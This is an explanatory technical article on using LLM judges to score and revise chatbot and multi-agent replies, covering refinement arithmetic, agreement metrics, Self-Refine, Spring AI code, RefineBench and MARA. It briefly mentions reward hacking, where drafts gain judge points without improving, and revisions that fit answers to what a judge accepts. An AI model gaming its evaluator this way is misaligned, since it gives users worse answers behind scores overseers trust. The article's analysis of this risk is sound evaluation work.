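# Using LLM judges to score and refine multi-agent conversation output before it is shown

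## How a judge-driven refinement loop works

A chatbot built on a large language model normally shows the user its first attempt at a reply. In some systems, a second model first scores that attempt against written criteria and explains what is wrong with it, and the first model rewrites the text before the user sees anything. Developers apply this method to single replies and to multi-agent conversations, in which several models with different roles exchange messages or jointly produce one reply. In a shop's customer service, for instance, one agent might look up the returns policy while another writes to the customer.

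The generator is the model or group of agents that writes the draft and its revisions. The judge is a language model instructed to score the draft and, usually, to explain the score. It may be a different model from the generator or the same model with a different prompt. The judge uses a rubric, which is a list of criteria with a scale or a yes/no test for each. The gate is the rule for whether the system releases the draft or sends it back, based on the scores. A round is one judgment followed by one revision.

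### The steps of the loop

1. The generator writes a draft.
2. The judge scores the draft on each criterion in the rubric.
3. The judge writes feedback on the criteria that the draft failed.
4. The gate compares the scores with a threshold. If the draft passes, the system releases it and the loop ends.
5. If the draft fails, the generator revises it, with the original request and the feedback in its prompt.
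6. Steps 2 to 5 repeat until a draft passes or the generator has revised R times.
7. If no draft has passed by then, the system releases either the last draft or the one with the best score.

Some loops have no gate and run all R rounds regardless of the scores. Others add more stopping rules, because a revision can make the output worse. In tests reported in *CyberCorrect* (2026), 22.7% of a simple retry loop's corrections made the output worse. The rate fell to 8.2% with a loop that stopped when errors no longer shrank or the answer swung back and forth, and that kept old versions so it could return to one.

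The choice in step 7 matters for the same reason. *SELF-REFINE* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023), from which most of these loops derive, gives an example in which a model invents an acronym and scores each attempt out of 25. Its four attempts scored 11, 17, 12 and 17. A loop that stopped after the third attempt and released the latest draft would have shown the user the 12-point version, even though the second attempt had scored 17. Releasing the highest-scoring draft avoids this, but is only as reliable as the scores. A draft can gain points without getting better, a problem called reward hacking.

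### A sample rubric and judgment

Suppose a customer asks whether a shop will take back headphones bought 40 days ago, and mentions that the left side has gone silent. A policy agent reports that the shop accepts returns for 30 days and repairs faulty goods for free for two years. A writing agent then drafts a polite reply saying that the return period has ended, so the shop cannot help. The table shows an invented rubric and an invented judgment of that draft. To pass the gate, a draft needs a "yes" on the yes/no test and at least 3 on each scale.

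| Criterion | Test | Result | Written feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deals with the customer's actual problem | 1 to 4 | 2 | The reply covers the return but ignores the silent left side. |
| Uses the relevant facts the policy agent found | Yes/no | No | The two-year repair guarantee is missing. |
| Gives the customer a next step | 1 to 4 | 1 | Explain how to send the headphones in for repair. |
| Has a courteous tone | 1 to 4 | 4 | No change needed. |

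The draft fails on three criteria, and the writing agent receives the three comments along with its draft. If the gate used only the average score, a high score for politeness would partly offset low scores for helpfulness, which is one reason to set a minimum for each criterion.

### Where the judge sits

With several agents at work, a developer can put the judge in three places.

The judge can run after each agent's turn, for example by checking the policy agent's findings before the writing agent receives them. This stops an early mistake from spreading to later turns, but it requires a judgment for every turn. The judge also has to score each turn before its effect on the final reply is known.

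When the judge runs after the agents' outputs are merged, it scores only the reply that the user will read. This is the cheapest position, but the judge must be given the agents' working material as well as the reply. Without the policy agent's report, a judge could not detect that the headphone reply left out the guarantee.

**A judge that reads the whole transcript** can find faults that no single turn contains, such as two agents contradicting each other. The system can revise the transcript only if the agents finish their conversation before the user sees any of it. If the user takes part in the conversation, they have already seen the earlier turns, so the judge's feedback can improve only later ones.

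All three positions conflict with streaming, the common practice of displaying words as the model produces them. A judge needs a complete draft, and a system cannot take back words that the user has already read. Any draft that might still fail has to stay hidden, so the user waits through drafting, scoring and rewriting. The system can stream the final revision only if the judge won't score it.

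### How many model calls a loop needs

The first draft takes one model call. Each round adds one call to judge the draft and one to revise it, for a total of 1 + 2R calls over R rounds, or seven calls for three rounds. A system that compares all the versions and releases the best must also score the final draft, which brings the three-round total to eight.

With a gate, these figures are upper limits. A first draft that passes takes two calls, and each revision adds two more.

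Using several agents increases the number of calls. In the headphone example, the draft takes two calls, one per agent. Three rounds bring the total to eight if only the writing agent revises, or 11 if both agents run again each round. Anthropic's *Common workflow patterns for AI agents* (2026) also describes loops in which several judges score different qualities at the same time. This adds calls to every round, but the judges work in parallel, so the user waits only for the slowest. The number of calls is only a rough measure of cost, because a revision prompt that includes all the earlier drafts and comments is much longer than the original question.

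### When a round helps

A round can repair a bad draft, and it can also spoil a good one. Whether it helps on balance depends on five quantities:

- p is the share of drafts that are good before the round.
- s is the chance that the judge passes a good draft.
- t is the chance that the judge rejects a bad draft.
- f is the chance that a revision repairs a bad draft.
- b is the chance that a revision spoils a good draft.

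Bad drafts make up a share 1 − p. The judge rejects a fraction t of them and the revision repairs a fraction f of those, so the round gains (1 − p)tf. On the other side, the judge wrongly rejects a fraction 1 − s of the good drafts and the revision spoils a fraction b of those, a loss of p(1 − s)b. The share of good drafts after the round, p′, is therefore

p′ = p + (1 − p)tf − p(1 − s)b

Let s = 0.9, t = 0.6, f = 0.5 and b = 0.2, values assumed only to illustrate the formula. Revising every draft without a gate is the special case in which the judge rejects everything, so s = 0 and t = 1.

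| Share of good drafts before the round | After one round with the gate | After one round without a gate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.708 | 0.680 |
| 0.95 | 0.946 | 0.785 |

The same judge and generator help in one row and do harm in the other. Gains and losses balance where p = tf / (tf + (1 − s)b), which is 0.9375 with the gate and about 0.71 without it. Above that level, a round does more harm than good. With the gate, a round has a 30% chance of repairing a bad draft and only a 2% chance of damaging a good one, but at p = 0.95 there are 19 good drafts for every bad one, so the expected damage exceeds the expected repairs. *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (2026) describes this as a base-rate effect that is especially relevant to reasoning models, which already answer most questions correctly. As generators improve, a loop that once helped can start to do harm without any change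 in its code.

Researchers have measured most of these quantities, usually in loops where a model checks its own answers. *Correction and Corruption* (2026) also treats repair and damage rates as separate numbers, and extends the audit from self-revision to steps in which one model operates on another's output. The judge's ability to detect errors varies widely between models. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) reports that GPT-3.5 detected 82% of its own errors and a Claude model only 10%. If t were 0.1 instead of 0.6 in the example, the gain from one round at p = 0.6 would shrink from 10.8 percentage points to 0.8.

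A stricter judge catches more bad drafts but also rejects more good ones. *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026) describes an experiment that measured both the share of wrong answers flagged and the share of right answers left alone. The experiment drew nine verdicts on each answer and compared revising when any verdict was negative, when most were, and only when all were. Requiring more negative verdicts before revising protects more right answers but lets more wrong ones through. When models verified their own work, correction broke more answers than it fixed over repeated rounds.

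What happens over several rounds follows from the same arithmetic. *Confidence v.s. Critique* (2024) defines two probabilities: the chance that a right answer is still right after revision, called the confidence level (CL), and the chance that a wrong answer becomes right, called the critique score (CS). In the terms used here, CL = 1 − (1 − s)b and CS = tf. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, showed that if both stay constant, the share of right answers after n rounds is

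pₙ = U − αⁿ(U − p₀), where U = CS / (1 − CL + CS) and α = CL − CS

Accuracy settles at U, the break-even point above, regardless of the quality of the first drafts. With the assumed numbers, p climbs from 0.6 to 0.708, 0.781 and 0.831 in three rounds, each gain about two thirds of the one before. Yang and colleagues tested the formula over five rounds on eight datasets and eight models, including GPT-4 Turbo and Llama3-8B. They estimated CL and CS from a single round, and the predicted curve closely matched the observed one. However, the models in those tests only received the question again, with no separate judge or gate, and all of them are now old.

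The formula assumes that the judge sees every draft in every round. If the loop instead releases a draft as soon as it passes, 16 of every 100 first drafts in the example are bad but pass the judge, so later rounds never revise them. Three rounds then give 0.756 instead of 0.831, but the average request needs about 2.8 calls instead of seven. Real loops will differ from both figures, because a draft that one repair has failed to fix is probably harder to fix than a fresh one, and quality is seldom simply good or bad.

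### Measuring agreement between judge and people

To estimate s and t, a developer has people label a sample of drafts and compares their labels with the judge's. The simplest summary is the percentage of drafts given the same label by both, but it can mislead. If nearly all drafts are good, a judge that passes every draft agrees with people nearly all the time.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It compares the observed agreement, Pₒ, with the agreement Pₑ that two raters would reach by chance if each kept their own overall rate of passes and fails:

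κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The assumed judge from the previous section has s = 0.9 and t = 0.6. When 60% of drafts are good, the judge and people agree on 78% of them, chance alone would give 54%, and kappa is 0.52. When 95% are good, raw agreement rises to 88.5%, but chance alone would give 83.75%, and kappa drops to 0.29. Kappa drops because there are fewer bad drafts, not because the judge has become worse, so a kappa from one collection of drafts does not carry over to another with a different share of failures.

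Rank correlation measures how closely the judge's ordering of drafts matches people's. Spearman's coefficient runs from −1 for reversed order, through 0 for no relation, to 1 for identical order. If people rank five drafts 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and the judge swaps only the top two, the coefficient is 0.9. Kendall's tau, a related measure, compares drafts in pairs. Here the judge orders nine of the ten pairs as people do and reverses one, so tau is (9 − 1) / 10 = 0.8.

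A judge that scores every draft one point too high still has a perfect rank correlation with the correct scores, so it works well for choosing the best of several drafts. But it works badly when drafts have to pass a fixed threshold, because the extra point lets weak drafts through.

### From Self-Refine to the evaluator-optimizer

Self-Refine uses the same model as generator and judge. Madaan and colleagues gave the model separate prompts for drafting, criticising and rewriting, each with worked examples, and did no additional training. The rewriting prompt included all earlier drafts and comments so that the model could avoid repeating mistakes. The loop ended after a set number of rounds, at most four in the main experiments, or when the feedback contained a signal to stop. *A Survey on Test-Time Scaling in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) classes this as sequential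 scaling, in which extra computation is spent on steps that each build on the one before. The alternative is parallel scaling, in which a model produces several independent answers and the system picks or combines them.

In the conversation task, one of seven, the model read a dialogue, wrote the next reply and scored it from 1 to 3 on ten qualities, including relevance, safety and whether it showed an understanding of the user. After up to three rounds, the system released the revision with the highest total score. It never released the first draft, so in the terms above this was revision without a gate.

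With GPT-4, a language model comparing the two versions chose the refined reply in 74.6% of cases and the first draft in 25.4%. These percentages show how often the refined reply was preferred, not how much better it was. People who compared the replies in 100 cases preferred the refined reply in 54%, preferred the first draft in 16%, and saw no difference in 30%. For GPT-3.5, those figures were 36%, 23% and 41%. The refined replies were generally longer and more engaging, which suits casual conversation but may not suit every other use.

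In the same experiments, the gains depended heavily on the feedback. On school mathematics, self-refinement moved GPT-4 only from 92.9% to 93.1%. ChatGPT's feedback was "everything looks good" in 94% of cases, so a wrong answer rarely triggered a real revision. GPT-3.5 gained nothing from self-refinement alone, but rose from 64.1% to 68.9% when an outside signal identified the wrong answers. On a task that involved reversing the sentiment of reviews, revision scored 43.2 with specific feedback, 31.2 with generic feedback, and 0 with no feedback.

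Madaan and colleagues also examined failures in the conversation task. In their sample, 25% of the feedback was incorrect and another 30% was too generic to be useful. A quarter of the revisions did not use the feedback, and a fifth introduced a new problem. Damage was therefore common, but the last figure is not the b of the formula, because a reply can acquire a flaw and still be acceptable.

The pattern got its current name, "evaluator-optimizer", in December 2024 from Anthropic's guide *Building effective agents*. In this workflow, one model call writes a response and another evaluates it, in a loop. The guide gives two signs that a task is suitable. Human comments would demonstrably improve the model's responses, and a model can supply similar comments. In the sample code, Anthropic's *Evaluator optimizer* (2024), the judge returns a verdict of pass, needs improvement or fail, and the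 generator receives all previous attempts. The code doesn't limit the number of rounds, and the judge is instructed to pass a response only if it has no further suggestions. A judge with those instructions can nearly always find something else to suggest. In the printed example, it sends back a program that it describes as generally correct, with suggestions for better error handling and more documentation.

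By March 2026 Anthropic's advice had become more cautious. It told developers to set both a quality threshold and a maximum number of rounds, because otherwise the evaluator keeps finding minor issues long after quality has levelled off. It advised against using the loop when first attempts are already good enough, when users need an immediate response, or when the criteria are too subjective for a model to apply consistently. It also recommended using ordinary software instead of a judge for any check that software can do, such as checking code style.

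### A current implementation: Spring AI

Spring AI is a toolkit for adding language models to Java programs. *LLM Response Evaluation with Spring AI* (Tzolov, 2025) gives complete example code for a judge-driven loop, which developers can copy, and the toolkit's documentation includes the same code as a guide. Spring's reference page for looping components, *Recursive Advisors*, lists only two built-in ones, and neither uses a judge. One runs tool calls, and the other uses ordinary code to check whether the output has the required data format, retrying up to three times by default.

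The judge in the example gives each answer a single overall rating from 1 to 4, where 1 is terrible, 2 misses key aspects of the question, 3 is mostly helpful but could be improved, and 4 is excellent. It also returns a rationale and specific feedback. The demonstration sets the threshold at 4 and allows 15 retries, with Claude as the generator and a smaller model trained for evaluation as the judge. Tzolov uses separate models to avoid a model's bias towards its own writing. Since the code judges every draft, including the last, a request that never passes uses 16 drafts and 16 judgments, or 32 calls, plus any the generator needs for tools.

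On a retry, this code sends the generator the original question and the latest feedback but, unlike the loop described earlier, not the failed draft. The generator therefore writes a new answer and may lose things that the rejected draft got right. When the retries run out, the program releases the last draft, even if an earlier one scored higher, and logs a warning that the user does not see. An application that must not show failed drafts needs a different final step, such as a fixed apology or a transfer to a person.

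The 2025 guide warned that looping components did not work with streaming and could raise costs. The current reference page describes how to count tokens, the units of text that providers charge for, in streamed loops too. It tells developers to add up usage across all rounds, because the program otherwise reports usage for only the last call. In *Spring AI 2.0.1 Available Now*, Tzolov (2026) announced a configurable limit on tool calls per request and called a loop that never ends "an expensive failure mode".

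Spring's *LLM Response Evaluation with LLM-as-a-Judge* supports the method by citing research in which judges agreed with people up to 85% of the time, while people agreed with each other 81% of the time. Those percentages are not corrected for chance, and they come from other judges on other tasks. The guide's demonstration better shows what a judge can and cannot catch. A deliberately faulty weather tool reports −255 °C in Paris, the judge rejects the answer as physically impossible, and the next attempt passes with 15 °C. The judge is right to reject the answer, although its reason is wrong because absolute zero is about −273 °C. If the tool had reported 25 °C on a 15 °C day, nothing in the loop could have detected the error, because the judge sees only the question and the answer.

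## RefineBench: refining with and without being told what is missing

A revision can fail because the generator cannot identify what is wrong with its draft, or because it cannot fix a problem it has identified. *RefineBench* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) separated these causes by having language models revise the same drafts with different amounts of feedback. It tested 34 models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1. Each model answered exam questions alone, so the results concern single answers, not conversations between agents.

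### Tasks, checklists and scoring

The benchmark has 1,000 tasks in 11 fields, including 321 in mathematics, 185 in the humanities and social sciences, 163 in statistics and 142 in law. Sources include the California bar exam, essay exams from South Korean universities and Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions. Some tasks have one correct answer and others call for an essay.

Each task has its own checklist of yes/no questions, with an average of 9.9 and a maximum of 23. Some exam bodies had already written checklists, but for most tasks Lee and colleagues had GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 3.7 write one from the question and a reference answer, then edited it by hand. Experts with doctorates reviewed a sample of 854 items and considered 96.1% of them suitable.

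GPT-4.1 judged every draft against its checklist. This produces two scores:

- The item score is the percentage of checklist items that a draft meets.
- The pass rate is the percentage of drafts that meet every item on their checklist.

The pass rate is much stricter, because a draft that meets nine items out of ten fails. GPT-4.1's first drafts met 67.9% of the items, but only 23.4% of the drafts passed.

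### Three amounts of feedback

- **Self-refinement:** The model receives only an instruction to keep refining its answer, or to reply with a stop signal if nothing is left to improve. The judge scores each draft, but the model never sees the scores.
- **Guided refinement:** The model receives the checklist items that its draft failed, reworded as instructions. "Does the response explain…" becomes "The response should explain…".
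- **Partly guided refinement:** The model hears about failures on only some of the items, which in the main experiment meant half of the checklist.

Each run has up to five turns, consisting of the original draft and at most four revisions. The RefineBench code reuses the self-refinement first drafts for the other conditions, so no condition starts from better drafts than another.

RefineBench's self-refinement condition lacks the separate criticism step used in Madaan and colleagues' Self-Refine, so poor results in this condition do not rule out gains from Self-Refine.

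### One task over three turns

In one of the law tasks, Steve agrees to sell Belle a lakeside plot with five 100-year-old oaks for $400,000. The contract gives her a right of way to the access road, but names the wrong road. Steve then gets a $550,000 offer from someone else, tells Belle he will not honour the contract, and plans to cut down the oaks. The question is which court orders could get Belle the land, and what money she could claim if she cannot have it.

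The checklist has 15 items. The task is real, but the drafts and scores below are invented to show the procedure. Suppose the first draft covers an order to protect the trees, an order to complete the sale, and damages of $150,000. It meets 12 items and misses three points:

- A court can correct the name of the road in the contract.
- Steve might argue that Belle waited too long or acted wrongly.
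- A court can reduce the price if the oaks are already gone.

| Condition | What the model receives after draft 1 | Items met by draft 2 | Items met by draft 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-refinement | An instruction to continue or stop | 12 of 15 | 12 of 15 |
| Partly guided | The point about the road name | 13 of 15 | 13 of 15 |
| Guided | All three missing points | 14 of 15 | 15 of 15 |

Without feedback, the model improves the headings and expands sections that were already adequate. In the guided run, draft 2 mentions delay but does not apply the argument to Belle. That item fails again, the model receives it a second time, and draft 3 passes. Only draft 3 would count towards the pass rate.

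### Scores by turn

The table shows percentage pass rates for three of the strongest models and the weakest model that Lee and colleagues tested in both conditions.

| Model | Condition | Turn 1 | Turn 2 | Turn 3 | Turn 4 | Turn 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Self-refinement | 29.5 | 30.7 | 31.1 | 31.1 | 31.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Guided | 29.5 | 76.4 | 87.9 | 92.3 | 94.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Self-refinement | 18.7 | 20.8 | 20.8 | 20.8 | 20.8 |
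| Claude Opus 4.1 | Guided | 18.7 | 81.7 | 94.3 | 97.2 | 98.4 |
| GPT-5 | Self-refinement | 27.5 | 28.3 | 29.2 | 29.5 | 29.1 |
| GPT-5 | Guided | 27.5 | 64.8 | 73.9 | 76.9 | 79.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (Qwen 1.5B) | Self-refinement | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (Qwen 1.5B) | Guided | 0.5 | 10.6 | 14.8 | 19.3 | 22.7 |

Without feedback, no model's pass rate changed by more than 2.6 percentage points between the first turn and the last. It rose for 14 models and fell for 20. Most models stopped refining around the third or fourth turn on average, although even the best of them failed more than two thirds of the tasks. Some gains were larger in law, where Claude Opus 4.1 improved by 7.8 points and Gemini 2.5 Pro by 5.0.

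A steady pass rate can hide a loss of quality. The full-size DeepSeek-R1 kept a pass rate of about 8% throughout self-refinement, while its item score fell from 44.8% to 34.5%. Most of the drop occurred between turns 2 and 3, when 19.1% of all items went from met to unmet and only 8.1% went from unmet to met. That revision lost about 43% of the items the previous draft had met and fixed about 14% of those it had missed.

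With guided refinement, ten of the 16 proprietary models passed at least 90% of the tasks by turn 5. Of the 18 open models, whose weights anyone can download, only DeepSeek-R1 did so. Llama 3.1 405B, one of the largest open models, reached only 64.9%, although the paper's summary says large open models reach near-perfect levels.

Most of the gain from guided refinement came from the first revision. For Claude Opus 4.1, successive revisions cut the remaining failures by 77%, 69%, 51% and 43%. Yang and colleagues' formula assumes a constant repair rate, so it would overestimate how many failures later rounds fix.

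GPT-5 had the second-best pass rate without feedback, but with guidance it surprisingly finished behind Qwen2.5 72B, an older open model that reached 88.1%. The 10,000-token output limit may partly explain this. GPT-5's first drafts passed more often than GPT-4.1's but met fewer items overall (53.4% against 67.9%), as one would expect if some answers were cut off. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that a different limit could change the results.

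In the partly guided condition, models reliably fixed the failures listed in the feedback but often left the others. In a judge-driven loop, a fault the judge misses will therefore probably reach the user. The more faults a draft has, the more likely the judge is to miss at least one. If a draft has three faults and the judge has an independent 80% chance of detecting each, it will report all three only 51% of the time.

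### Knowing the criteria without the verdicts

Lee and colleagues also gave two models the full checklist without saying which items their drafts had failed. The pass rates for this and the other conditions are below.

| Model | Information given | Turn 2 | Turn 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | None | 30.7 | 31.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Checklist only | 70.7 | 75.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Failed items | 76.4 | 94.7 |
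| Llama 3.1 70B | None | 4.8 | 4.6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Checklist only | 45.0 | 48.2 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Failed items | 43.2 | 69.7 |

After one revision, the checklist alone helped Gemini nearly as much as the judge's verdicts did, and helped Llama slightly more than they did. The verdicts made a large difference only in later turns, adding an extra 19 points for Gemini and 21.5 for Llama by turn 5.

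A developer who plans only one round should therefore first try putting the rubric in the generator's prompt, which requires no judge. Including the rubric in the prompt for the first draft might make the revision unnecessary as well, but RefineBench did not test this.

### Whether a deployed judge could give the same feedback

The guided condition shows that many models can act on correct, specific feedback, but not that a judge in a working product could supply it. The RefineBench judge has a checklist that usually comes from a reference answer, and a product answering a new question has no reference answer.

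When GPT-4.1 refined its answers alone, it went from 23.4% to 21.8%. With feedback from a copy of itself that had the checklist, it reached 95.5%. The generator and the judge were the same model, so the judge's advantage came from the checklist. A GPT-4.1 judge without the checklist might still do better than plain self-refinement, since it would be prompted to look for faults, but the experiment gives no reason to expect anything near 95%.

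Some checklist items also reveal part of the answer. In the law task, a model that receives the item about reducing the price no longer has to think of that remedy. An ecology task asks which three of eight entries are correct, and one of its checklist items names them as 1, 4 and 8, so a model that fails this item receives the solution as feedback. Lee and colleagues do not report how much of the gain from guided refinement comes from items like this.

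The scoring is also weakened by using the same judge and checklist for both the feedback and the final score. If GPT-4.1 wrongly rejects an item, the generator rewrites the answer until GPT-4.1 accepts it, and the benchmark records an improvement. In a sample of 100 verdicts, GPT-4.1 agreed with the experts 90% of the time. This figure is not corrected for chance and does not separate wrongly accepted items from wrongly rejected ones.

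If GPT-4.1 wrongly rejected one in ten satisfied items, independently, a perfect answer to a ten-item task would pass only 35% of the time. Pass rates of 98% therefore suggest either that the judge's errors are mostly accepting items that aren't satisfied, or that repeated revision fits the answers to what the judge accepts. Either way, the true share of fully correct answers could be lower than the pass rate.

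A fairer test would keep the final grading separate from the feedback. It would also limit what the feedback can reveal, as in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026), where the model call that writes the feedback does not include the rubric.

A product also needs a source for its criteria. A general rubric can include "deals with the customer's problem" but cannot list the points that a particular legal answer should cover. A model could write a new rubric for each request, but *Rubricon* (2026) found that machine-written rubrics only partly matched expert ones. Before refinement, their average alignment with the expert rubrics (ρ) ranged from 0.34 to 0.42 across four benchmarks. Two rounds of refinement raised the overall average by 17.6%, to about 0.43.

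In the guided runs with Gemini 2.5 Pro, the GPT-4.1 judge cost an average of $0.028 and took 22.9 seconds per task.

### Newer models and imperfect feedback

Models can fail to fix an error even when they are told exactly what is wrong. *CCTU* (2026) tested newer models on tasks that required using software tools under complex constraints. When a model broke a constraint, a checking program gave it detailed feedback on the error. Claude Opus 4.6 corrected 65.36% of its errors, the other models corrected fewer than 60%, and the older o3 corrected 18.57%. Extended reasoning helped some models and made others worse, apparently because they persisted with a wrong approach. These are repair rates for individual errors, so they are not directly comparable with RefineBench pass rates, but they show that near-perfect guided refinement on exam questions does not carry over to every kind of task.

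RefineBench also cannot fully explain why some models revise better than others, because each model starts from its own draft and receives different feedback. *Exact Feedback Is Not Control* (2026) raises this problem and compares models given the same draft and the same complete feedback. It also cites *Feedback Friction* (2025), in which models sometimes kept their wrong answers even after a critic with access to the correct answers gave them targeted feedback.

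Feedback in a real loop will often be worse than this. *Imperfect Visual Verification for Code Edition* (2026) examined loops in which one model edits the code for a drawing and another checks the result. Some of the feedback that led to errors was wrong because the checker misread the picture or misunderstood the instruction. Other feedback was correct but too vague to act on, or left out what the drawing already had right. A judge's verdicts can therefore be accurate even when its comments are of little use to the generator.

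A judge may also undervalue the most useful correction. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) looked at replies that still had the problem a user had complained about after one revision made without the complaint. The researchers revised these replies again, once with the complaint and once without it. The judge preferred the reply revised with the complaint to the earlier version, but when it compared the two new revisions, it preferred the one made without the complaint. A loop that released the version the judge preferred could therefore discard the revision aimed at the user's problem.

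## MARA: several agents refine a chatbot's reply before the user sees it

RefineBench tested single models on exam questions. A chatbot also has to fit its reply to the person asking and to the conversation so far. Jeong, Elangovan and colleagues (2025) tested refinement in conversations in *Adaptive Multi-Agent Response Refinement in Conversational Systems*. Their system, MARA, from Amazon and the South Korean university KAIST, has several agents rewrite a chatbot's reply before the user sees it.

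MARA's agents revise the draft and explain their changes, but no judge or agent scores it, and nothing checks the last revision before the user sees it. The researchers used a judge only in their experiments, to score the finished replies. The results are still relevant to judge-driven loops because the researchers compared MARA with Self-Refine and with debates between models.

### How the agents divide the work

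MARA has five agents, each a language model with its own prompt:

- **The responding agent** writes the draft. Its prompt contains the user's question and, if available, a keyword for the topic.
- **The planner** reads the question, the draft, the keyword and a short profile of the user's interests. It chooses which refiners will act and in what order, and explains both choices. It can also choose none, which releases the draft unchanged.
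- **The fact refiner** corrects factual errors.
- **The persona refiner** adapts the reply to the user's profile.
- **The coherence refiner** makes the reply follow from the conversation.

The refiners work one after another. Each receives the question, the original draft, the latest version and the planner's explanation. It states whether the reply passes its check, gives reasons, and rewrites the reply. The verdict and reasons resemble a judge's written feedback, but the same model call also makes the revision.

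The fact refiner has no search tool or reference text, so it can correct errors using only what the underlying model learned in training. Jeong and colleagues suggest adding document retrieval in future work.

### One reply from draft to final version

In one of the paper's examples, a user writes "Wow, this is amazing! What is this?" The topic is the Galusha House, a historic house in Vermont, and the user's profile mentions an interest in history.

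1. The responding agent apologises that it does not know what "this" refers to and asks for more detail.
2. The planner chooses the coherence refiner, to supply the missing context, and then the persona refiner. It leaves out the fact refiner because the draft contains no facts to check.
3. The coherence refiner names the Galusha House and describes it as a well-preserved example of early American architecture.
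4. The persona refiner addresses the user as someone who appreciates historic houses. It adds that the house has ties to the Underground Railroad, the network that helped people escape slavery, and offers to say more about its history or architecture.

The final reply is clearly more useful than the draft. However, before the other agents added any facts, the planner had decided that fact-checking was unnecessary. The house has a reported link to the Underground Railroad, so the reply was right, but no agent had checked it.

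A better prompt for the responding agent might also have prevented the problem. The coherence refiner has instructions to assume that the opening question is about the keyword and not to ask for clarification, but the responding agent does not.

In another example, a user asks about lakes near Chaos Crags, a group of lava domes in California. MARA's final reply says that lava flows created Manzanita Lake about 1,100 years ago, but the lake formed when a rock avalanche dammed a stream about 300 years ago. Jeong and colleagues present this reply as factually correct, which shows that a fluent, personalised answer can hide an error.

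### Comparison with Self-Refine and debate

The main tests used 100 conversations from each of three datasets. PersonaChat requires replies that suit a person's interests, INSCIT requires facts from Wikipedia, and FoCus requires both. Every agent used Claude 3 Sonnet except the fact refiner, which used the stronger Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In a variant called MARA*, the fact refiner used Claude 3 Sonnet too.

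The judge was GPT-4o mini, using a scoring method called G-Eval. It rated coherence, naturalness and engagingness from 1 to 3, and groundedness, meaning accurate use of the relevant fact, from 0 to 1. The overall score converts each rating to a 0–100 scale and averages the four. For FoCus, eight people also rated replies to 288 queries from five of the systems. Jeong and colleagues report these overall scores:

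| Method | PersonaChat, judge | INSCIT, judge | FoCus, judge | FoCus, people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No refinement | 34.98 | 65.07 | 56.71 | 65.50 |
| Self-Refine | 58.41 | 57.83 | 47.07 | 44.38 |
| SPP | 45.55 | 65.74 | 60.47 | 64.63 |
| LLMvLLM | 12.57 | 51.59 | 30.92 | Not rated |
| MADR | 23.21 | 52.89 | 34.71 | 43.50 |
| MultiDebate | 34.70 | 61.70 | 54.81 | Not rated |
| MARA* | 60.24 | 67.79 | 68.77 | Not rated |
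| MARA | 62.00 | 72.61 | 74.51 | 82.88 |

Self-Refine greatly improved the PersonaChat replies but made replies worse on both datasets that required facts. On FoCus, people scored its replies 21 points below the unrefined drafts. Madaan and colleagues' raters usually preferred Self-Refine's replies, but they were comparing casual conversation and saw the same ten quality criteria that the model had used to write its feedback. Those criteria barely cover accuracy, so a loop can improve a reply by them while making it less accurate.

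SPP, in which one model plays several roles within a single prompt, made little difference to the human ratings. The other three baselines use discussion between models. In LLMvLLM, one model cross-examines another about its claims. In MADR, two models debate the errors in a reply until a judge decides that they agree. In MultiDebate, several models answer the question and criticise each other's answers.

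All three scored lower than no refinement on every dataset, including two additional ones for role-play and technical support, although MultiDebate was only 0.28 points behind on PersonaChat. The three methods are designed to check facts or improve reasoning, so their low engagingness scores are unsurprising. But LLMvLLM and MADR also lowered groundedness on all three main datasets. MADR's judge decides when the debate can end and doesn't rate the reply, so its result is weak evidence about judges that use a quality rubric.

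The human ratings by criterion show where MARA gained most. The last column gives the rank correlation between the judge's scores and people's.

| Criterion | No refinement | Self-Refine | MARA | Judge–human correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence (1–3) | 2.53 | 2.04 | 2.69 | 0.51 |
| Groundedness (0–1) | 0.57 | 0.36 | 0.79 | 0.48 |
| Naturalness (1–3) | 2.47 | 1.86 | 2.61 | 0.35 |
| Engagingness (1–3) | 2.10 | 1.93 | 2.75 | 0.58 |

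Engagingness and groundedness account for more than three quarters of the overall gain. These human ratings are the best evidence for MARA because they do not depend on an LLM judge. However, the paper does not report how well the raters agreed or whether they knew which system had written each reply.

### One refiner, several refiners and repeated revision

Jeong and colleagues also tested simpler versions of the system on FoCus, again with the G-Eval judge. Small differences from the first table are due to rounding.

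| Refinement | Overall score |
|---|---|
| None | 56.75 |
| Coherence refiner only | 62.25 |
| Persona refiner only | 68.38 |
| Fact refiner only | 68.75 |
| One refiner covering all three aspects | 67.50 |
| The same single refiner, repeated | 61.20 |
| MARA | 74.38 |

A single pass by one general refiner achieved about 60% of MARA's gain. When that refiner revised its own output repeatedly, it lost more than half of its improvement, and its scores for coherence, groundedness and engagingness fell. Jeong and colleagues suggest that repetition amplified early errors.

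Quality rose and then fell, so the later revisions probably repaired less or damaged more than the first. With constant repair and damage rates, quality would normally move steadily towards one level. A gate might have stopped the process after the first pass, but the experiment did not include one.

Written criticism helped even without scores. When the refiners rewrote replies without first checking them and giving reasons, the overall score, calculated from the four criteria, fell from 74.4 to about 69.4. When the refiners did not receive the planner's explanation, it fell to about 71.1.

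### What the planner adds

MARA used an average of 4.4 agents per query on FoCus, including the responding agent and the planner, so an average of 2.4 of the three refiners took part. Running all three refiners in a fixed order takes only four agents because it needs no planner, so the planner slightly increases the number of calls.

MARA scored 74.4 for quality, compared with about 67 to 71 for the three fixed refiner orders that the researchers tested. A five-agent setup in which the refiners worked separately and their versions were then merged scored about 68.

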